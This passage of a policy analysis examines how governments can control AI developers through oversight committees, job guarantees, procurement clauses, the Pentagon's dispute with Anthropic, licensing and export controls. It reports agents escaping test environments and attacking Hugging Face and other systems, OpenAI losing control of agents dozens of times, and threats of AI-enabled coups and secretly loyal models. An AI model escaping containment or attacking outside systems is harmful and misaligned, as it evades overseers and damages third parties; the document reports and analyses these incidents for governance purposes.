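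Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered questions about how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

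### What happened in the first year

The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had delayed others by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, reports this testimony and says Kolter recalled no resistance from the company. The testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a release, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what worried the committee or what changed during the delays.

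The most serious known failure involved models that OpenAI had not yet released. In July 2026 the company disclosed that about 700 agents running on these experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests but decided the tests did not need to stop. They resumed the tests on 7 July, after the agents had crashed an internal server. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warnings.

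The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded safer tests. But its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a committee has formal authority, which is the right to decide, but little real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

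OpenAI has since strengthened the committee by adding Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at the company. He joined on 9 September 2026 and became the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second such director. The nonprofit's other nine directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy review that credits OpenAI with meeting only the minimum requirement.

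In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes the pause as costly to the company but does not mention the committee, so the pause may have been the managers' own decision.

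California, meanwhile, used its ordinary legal powers. It served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued both the company and the nonprofit on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the subpoenas mostly with public or redacted material.

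OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also lists the safeguards OpenAI says it has added. The court has not yet decided the case. California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, so it did not need the 2025 agreement to bring the case. The state had also needed subpoenas despite the quarterly meetings.

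In the complaint, California's lawyers showed how serious the danger is by quoting a sentence that appears in Christiano's statement, attributing it only to current and former OpenAI employees. His candour thus became evidence against the nonprofit he had just joined as a director. Future directors may conclude that they should write less, so a government that relies on them for information should protect them when they speak openly.

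### Promises about jobs

There are four kinds of staffing guarantee, covering the number and location of jobs, workers' nationality or security clearance, particular posts, and resources for safety work. OpenAI's agreement with California has weak provisions of the first kind. The preamble mentions expected hiring in the state but gives no number, and the promise to keep the headquarters there is subject to the directors' other duties. The state would struggle to prove a breach if OpenAI hired nobody in California next year.

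British rules on such promises became stricter after the American food company Kraft bought the chocolate maker Cadbury in 2010. During the bidding, Kraft said it believed it could keep open Cadbury's Somerdale factory, near Bristol, which Cadbury had planned to close. A week after winning control, Kraft announced that it would close the factory, with the loss of about 400 jobs. The Takeover Panel, which supervises British takeovers, publicly criticised Kraft for making the statement without reasonable grounds, but the factory still closed.

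From 2011 the Panel expected bidders to keep to their stated plans for at least a year, unless circumstances changed materially. In 2015 it separated statements of intention from "post-offer undertakings", which must be specific and have a time limit, and which the Panel can ask a court to enforce. Kraft had expressed a belief about Somerdale. Under the new rules, a government could ask a bidder to choose between stating an intention and making a binding promise.

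When SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, it chose to make a binding promise to at least double Arm's British workforce of roughly 1,700 within five years and to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge. SoftBank met the hiring target by the deadline in September 2021. Six months later, after a plan to sell Arm to Nvidia collapsed, Arm said it would cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, mostly in Britain and the United States.

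The undertaking worked as written. It set a starting number, a target and a date, and the cuts came after it had expired. A government that wants jobs to last should therefore ask for a minimum staffing level that continues for some years after the target date. It should also expect to offer the owner something in return for giving up the freedom to shrink the company in bad times.

### Passports, clearances and named posts

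Guarantees about nationality or clearance are easy to check, because an authority can look at a passport or a clearance certificate. Such guarantees cover the outside directors of foreign-owned defence contractors and the British directors whom BAE's articles require. Applying such a rule to a whole research staff could do great damage. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A developer limited to American citizens would lose many of its best people to competitors, including some competitors abroad. It makes more sense to require clearances only for the few employees who can copy model weights or see classified work.

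A guarantee can also concern a particular post. OpenAI's agreement names Kolter as the first chair of the safety committee, and foreign-owned defence contractors must have a security officer. Whether such a post is useful to the government depends on who holds it, because managers who can replace a stubborn head of safety with an obliging one can do so without breaking the company's promise. Appointments and dismissals should therefore require government approval, and the holder should be able to speak to the government without a manager's permission. Some bills in Congress would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies.

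### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise of the fourth kind. It set up a team to work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, for systems much more capable than humans. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. *Fortune*, citing several people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%.

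Outsiders could not check the pledge because OpenAI never published how much computing it had or how much the team used. Even the amount promised was unclear. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing in the first year, and three times as much in each following year. Over four years it has 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. "20%" could then mean any of the following:

| Meaning of the pledge | Units for safety over four years | Share of all computing |
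|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's computing, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the first year's amount, repeated every year | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's computing | 800 | 20% |

OpenAI referred to computing secured "to date", which fits the first two meanings better than the third. A casual reader would probably have assumed the third, which is 40 times as generous as the first.

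A binding guarantee of computing for safety work should state the unit, such as hours of use on a given type of chip, the total to which the percentage applies, and the period it covers. It should also require records that an auditor can inspect. It should define safety work narrowly, because otherwise the developer could count ordinary product improvements. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, is a kind of alignment work that also makes the chatbot easier to sell. Even a well-measured guarantee secures only effort, since researchers can use their full share of computing and still not make the next model safe.

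The 2025 agreement with California instead requires OpenAI's company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about how much that is, the nonprofit's board decides. This avoids setting an arbitrary percentage. But nine directors sit on both boards, so they would, in effect, be deciding what the nonprofit can demand from a company they also direct. A minimum number of full-time staff for the safety committee would be easier to enforce.

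### The people who matter

Guaranteeing any given headcount may not be enough, because a few people may matter more than the rest. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and several dozen staff of Windsurf, a company that made AI coding tools, in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 other employees stayed. The deal would not have broken a promise to keep 80% of the staff, even though the company lost its leaders and much of its research team.

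The law offers little help in retaining staff, because courts do not order people to keep working for an employer, and California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Staff can even force a board to reverse a decision. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the formal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but when they did so in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

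The objection is decisive against using a headcount to keep a country's lead in AI research, but much weaker where the government wants jobs for their own sake or enough trained people to keep an essential service running. For the few employees who are hard to replace, a government could borrow the key-person clause used in investment funds, which lets investors stop supplying new money if named managers leave. Larkspur might promise to tell the government within two days if its head of safety or head of security resigns, and to release no frontier model until an approved successor has reviewed the tests. This would give managers a reason to treat those two people well without forcing either to stay. It would also give both of them considerable bargaining power, so the government should let an approved deputy carry out the review if finding a successor takes more than a month.

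## Contract protections when the government is a customer

A government that buys a developer's models can ask for protections in the contract without needing a special share, a board seat or a new statute, though a small customer can demand less than a large one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of such a deal. In it, Judge Rita Lin describes how the Pentagon bought Anthropic's models and then excluded the company.

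### Eight clauses

Suppose Larkspur, the invented AI developer, sells the American government models for office work and for classified systems. The wordings below are only suggestions.

1. Permitted uses. A developer may forbid a use after the government has come to rely on it. "The government may use the model for any lawful purpose not listed in Annex A. Larkspur may add to the annex only with the government's written consent." Such clauses usually fail because the two sides agree on the words and later disagree about what they cover. A ban on "autonomous weapons", for instance, leaves open how much a person must do before a strike. Worked examples in the annex help.

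2. Continued service. The supplier may leave, or give scarce computing to customers who pay more. "Larkspur will keep each model available for 24 months after delivery, at the agreed speed and capacity, and will not suspend service during a dispute." Without the last few words, Larkspur could win an argument by switching the model off. The remedy is the weak point, because courts usually award money and suppliers usually cap what they owe, while an army needs a working system.

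3. Notice of model changes. A new version may refuse tasks that the old one did. "Larkspur will give 60 days' notice of a new version, supply it for testing and keep the old one running until the government accepts the replacement." This is easiest where the government runs its own copy. If the government puts off upgrades for too long, it ends up with an obsolete model that Larkspur no longer wants to support.

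4. Security rules. Thieves or saboteurs may reach the system through the supplier's staff. "Only people with a security clearance may handle the government's prompts or its version of the weights. Larkspur will report any intrusion within 24 hours and admit inspectors." Breaches often come through a subcontractor that the rules forgot to cover. A clearance also concerns people, buildings and networks, and does not establish that the model behaves as intended.

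5. Consent to change of control. The supplier may acquire an owner the government distrusts. "If anyone gains more than 25% of Larkspur's votes without the government's consent, the government may end the contract and still receive the help promised in clause 8." Federal rules already stop a supplier from transferring a government contract to another company without agreement. They do not cover a buyer who acquires the supplier's shares, since the contract then stays with the same company. Even a well-drafted clause only lets the government walk away from a service it needs, which is why a special share suits this decision better.

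6. A copy of the weights held by a third party. The supplier may go bankrupt. "Larkspur will deposit the weights of every model in government service, with the software and instructions for running them, with an agreed custodian. The custodian will release them if Larkspur becomes insolvent or stops the service for more than 72 hours." Companies have long protected themselves this way when they buy software. Deposits are often incomplete or out of date, and nobody notices until the emergency, so the custodian should run the model once a year as a trial. The copy also gives thieves a second target.

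7. The right to take over operation. The supplier may still exist but fail to do the job. "If the service stays below the agreed level for seven days, the government may run it with Larkspur's equipment, licences and staff until Larkspur can resume." Britain's transport department keeps a public train operator in reserve and used it in 2018 to take over services on the East Coast main line. The right is worth little to a government that has nobody able to run the system, and Larkspur's engineers may resign.

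8. Help in moving to another supplier. The government may be unable to leave a supplier it no longer wants. "For 12 months after the contract ends, for whatever reason, Larkspur will keep the model running, hand over the government's data and test results, and help the new supplier, at the prices in Annex B." This fails when no other supplier is ready.

The handover period in clause 8 affects how long the government could be without a supplier. If a new supplier needs T months to start work and the old one stays for N, the gap is T − N months. The Pentagon's vetting of Anthropic for a top-secret clearance took 18 months, and in 2026 the Pentagon planned to remove its products within six months. A replacement that began the same vetting on the day of the break would have left a gap of a year, but one that already had its clearance might have left none. Washington Technology's *Judge rules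 Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, as saying in May that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model.

Clauses 6 and 7 also require a licence to use the weights, which a customer does not get by paying for a service. In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. Its quarrel with Anthropic began within five months. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the quarrel showed that the department's strategy contradicted itself.

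### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets by itself. Judge Lin found that these two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

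In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

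The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's role in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's court papers included press reports identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael took the executive's question as a sign that the company might object to missions under way, although Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this operation.

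Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on them. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

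On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company received the notices on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Michael still required only one change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a passage on surveillance. The Pentagon's wording arguably allows whatever the law does not forbid, while Anthropic's allows only what some law permits. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

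### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the statutes must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin, in California, suspended the exclusion on 26 March, but the appeals court declined to do so on 8 April. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company weighed less than having judges manage military supplies during a war.

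Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
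| Less intrusive measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon could reasonably make a clean break |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it before the exclusion | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The difference comes partly from the statutes. Judge Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks, and found no reason to think a company arguing openly about contract terms would sabotage its own product. She also found that the wrong official had written the risk assessment. Regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

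Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that "manipulate" in section 4713 requires no bad motive. Training Claude to refuse certain tasks therefore qualified, however "noble" Anthropic's intentions. The National Law Review reports that the majority thought Judge Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent under the different statute she applied. The two rulings are therefore compatible on this point.

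The two rulings conflict over the Constitution, since both courts considered the same events. Judge Lin pointed out that nobody at the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and that the announcements attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating even after the company published its views. Michael's email of 4 March fits Judge Lin's account better, because officials who really feared sabotage would probably not have come within one phrase of agreeing a new contract. But the email also suggests that the Pentagon cared about the disputed term itself.

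The courts also disagreed about the technology. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training (MeriTalk, a news site on government technology). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals. One such refusal occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

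The majority's worry about updates has some basis, because the Pentagon tests every new model before using it but could miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual conditions. That risk applies to every developer's models, however, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

The Washington ruling applies well beyond AI. The National Law Review notes that the government could now treat an online software company as a risk because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to hostile or deceptive acts, because the words around it describe such acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's terms "or risk being designated a national security threat". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En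 Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

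For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Judge Lin's injunction protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to contractors for commercial work and to most of the civilian agencies that had cut it off.

### Who decides how an army uses a model?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but cannot remove a supplier's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do. For example, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call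 them in real time to get an exception to either restriction, which would be unworkable during a missile attack.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer may refuse to sell its product for a purpose the product cannot safely serve. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. On surveillance, he argued instead that obeying the law is not enough when the law is out of date. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT supported this argument in court. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) introduced a brief arguing that existing law gives people too little protection against AI surveillance. Suppliers may also refuse uses they simply think are wrong, as many companies refuse to make weapons at all.

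Anthropic has a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance, because a developer knows more than its customer about whether a model is reliable but has no special authority on whether surveillance law is adequate. That lack of authority does not oblige it to sell, though, and Hegseth himself told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

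The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon buying from another company, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do. It also gives the Pentagon a fair reason to keep Claude out of a contractor's weapons system, where a refusal could do as much harm as in the military's own. It does not justify Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized that ban. The government's threat to compel Anthropic's services under the Defense Production Act is also hard to reconcile with the claim that using Claude was dangerous.

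Anthropic's contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company told the court that a full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A government can therefore gain more bargaining power from controlling other companies' contracts than from its own purchases. Using that power in a dispute over terms also makes other suppliers wary. Washington Technology quotes an industry source who told the news site Nextgov/FCW in April that contractors feared losing work because of their public positions, however well they performed.

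### Contract terms that restrain the state

Most of the eight clauses protect the government from its supplier, but Anthropic's two restrictions protected other people from the government. Some researchers want many more terms of this kind.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, including people who already lead a government. A coup normally needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep working, and enough refusals can stop it. If AI systems did those people's jobs, the plotters would need far fewer human allies. The paper proposes several safeguards:

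- Developers should train models not to assist coups, and write the same rule into their terms of service for government contracts.
- Developers should have their models audited for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve a particular person or group.
- Governments should require these measures through procurement terms, regulation and legislation.
- Governments should buy military AI from several providers, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup.

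A promise in a contract will not stop a president who is ready to break the law, because the executive would be both the party in breach and the prosecutor. The supplier could sue, but with a system like Claude Gov it would not know how the government was using the model, so somebody else must be able to check. Larkspur's contract might provide: "The government will keep records of all instructions to the model for five years. The department's inspector general may read them at any time and must report any prohibited use to Congress within 30 days." Inspectors general are internal watchdogs, but the president can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. Giving cleared members of Congress access too would be safer.

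Training the model to refuse is a stronger restraint because it works even if nobody is watching. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that does this may be "manipulating" its product and so risks exclusion. The government could remove that risk by asking for the refusals in the contract, but the governments that most need restraint are the least likely to ask. Congress would do better to require certain refusals by law in every model the military buys.

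A developer that can train a model to refuse a president's unlawful order can also train it to obey the developer's chief executive. Larkspur should therefore have to disclose every refusal it builds into the government's version and let the government's evaluators test for undisclosed ones.

### Lessons from a bomb factory

A state can also own the site where sensitive work takes place and pay a company to run it. The American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos works this way. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, did too until 2021.

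The Ministry of Defence kept ownership of AWE's main sites, at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire, when private contractors took over managing them in 1993. The last contractor was a consortium of Jacobs, Serco and the American defence company Lockheed Martin, which held 51%. The consortium owned an operating company, AWE plc, which employed the staff. The ministry held a special share in AWE plc.

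The consortium's contract was due to run until 2025, but in November 2020 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced that the ministry would take over AWE plc, which it did on 1 July 2021. Wallace said that direct ownership would simplify the relationship and let the ministry manage the nuclear deterrent with more agility. The National Audit Office had reported in January 2020 that a new warhead assembly building at Burghfield was more than six years late, and that its expected cost had risen from £734 million to about £1.8 billion. The auditors partly blamed a decision to start building before the design was ready, a mistake that public ownership does not prevent.

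The takeover went smoothly because the ministry already owned the land and buildings, and the staff kept the same employer under a new owner. The separation between the company that did the work and the companies that managed it for profit mattered more than the special share.

Two parts of the arrangement could be applied to AI. The government could own the data centre where it runs its models, and the people who operate them could work for a separate company that the government can take over. Claude Gov already resembled the first part in one respect, since Anthropic lost all access to a model once it was in service. The second part would also let the government keep people who know how to run the models.

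Research would not transfer so easily. AWE has one customer and its warheads stay in service for decades, whereas an AI developer sells worldwide and replaces its models every few months. A government that took over Larkspur's operating company would have a working model and the staff to run it, but not the researchers and computing needed to produce the next one. Larkspur would also keep its own copy of the weights, so the takeover would give the government no say over releases to the public.

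The AWE structure is therefore most useful for strengthening clause 7 for classified work. Larkspur could place its operating staff in a subsidiary, Larkspur Defence, which would run the models on government machines. The contract would give the government an option to buy the subsidiary at a price fixed in advance if the service failed or Larkspur changed owners. Staff could still resign, but they would have less reason to, because their jobs, pay and place of work would stay the same.

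## Licence conditions and approval of model releases

A purchase contract covers only the models that the government uses. To control what a developer releases to everyone else, a government needs a rule, such as a licence requirement, that applies whether or not the developer wants to sell to it.

Unlike a special share, a licensing law applies published requirements to every company that carries on the licensed activity. The regulator can also suspend a licence whenever its holder breaks a condition, without waiting for the company to propose a decision that needs the state's consent.

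### How a nuclear licence works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power plants in a procedure with four stages.

1. Application. The company submits a safety analysis that describes the reactor, the accidents it could suffer and the systems that would contain them. NRC staff review the analysis, an independent committee of experts gives its opinion, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 for licences to build and run two new reactors, and received them in February 2012.

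2. Conditions. A first licence lasts up to 40 years. It sets detailed limits, such as how many emergency pumps must be working, and if too many fail the operator must repair them within a fixed number of hours or shut the reactor down. The operator can make minor changes alone but needs approval for those that would significantly affect safety. It also needs the NRC's consent before anyone else acquires control of the licence.

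3. Inspection. Resident inspectors work at each plant throughout the year. They can enter any part of it without notice and read its records. The NRC moves them to another plant after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

4. Sanction. The NRC can fine the operator, or change, suspend or revoke the licence. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. The plant did not restart until 1989.

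Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for checks by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision.

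An AI regulator could copy the four stages but not the timetable, because a reactor design changes little over decades, while an AI model would be obsolete long before a four-year review ended. The regulator would do better to license a developer's testing and security procedures, then check each new model against them within weeks. The licensing itself could be slow.

### June 2026, day by day

The American government had no such law when it began to control releases in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order that set up the voluntary framework for early access. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the order told the Treasury and the security agencies to develop a classified testing process to identify which models the framework should cover.

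Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before it exported or transferred its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models or gave any foreign person access to them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this covered foreigners anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

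Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic could now supply that model to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

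On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials what the models could do, and they had asked it to start with a limited release. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected to make the models widely available within weeks. Lutnick had reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release GPT-5.6 without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI is not known to have received a formal order, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models.

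Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department fully rescinded the controls on Anthropic at the end of June, though it "reserves the right to reevaluate". In mid-July, S&P Global (2026) described the reversal as only partial. Lau and colleagues' account seems right, because Tom's Hardware had already reported that users could access both models again.

The threat of export controls remained after the earlier controls ended. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure. The procedure is not really voluntary for a developer that can expect an export order if it declines to cooperate. By early August the White House had reportedly finished its framework but had not published it, according to MeriTalk's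 *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, so outsiders could not tell what developers had to do.

### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick's first letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let BIS tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

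Lawyers doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Under the export regulations, a company exports technology when it sends it abroad, and is also treated as exporting it when it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive the model's answers but never see its weights, design or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

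The government could reply that enough answers can reveal a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But programmers can, with effort, work backwards from finished software to something like its source code, and the regulations still do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore argues that the mere possibility of distillation is a weak basis for the order.

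It was also unclear whether a model counts as "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify that item in his letter. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might qualify, for instance if they explained how to make a controlled product, but the letter restricted the models themselves, whatever users asked them.

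The order's reach was also hard to justify. The rule on military intelligence covers specific listed countries, but the licence requirement applied to Canadians and Russians alike. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls about a week later, so the court had less reason to settle the question. Export law is poorly suited to controlling a public release. It would be a much safer legal basis for a rule on copying model weights, because a foreign recipient of the weights has the technology itself.

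The procedure drew as much criticism as the law. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but none of them had to approve the letter to Anthropic. Kessler said this was proper for such letters and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, assesses models independently. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The Commerce Department had formally imposed a licence requirement, but it worked much like a shareholder's veto because it applied to one company and officials decided privately whom to exempt.

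### Europe's powers after release

The European Union's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market. Companies do not need approval before releasing a model, but those with the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses to let it evaluate a model, whereas CAISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for access.

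The first big test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

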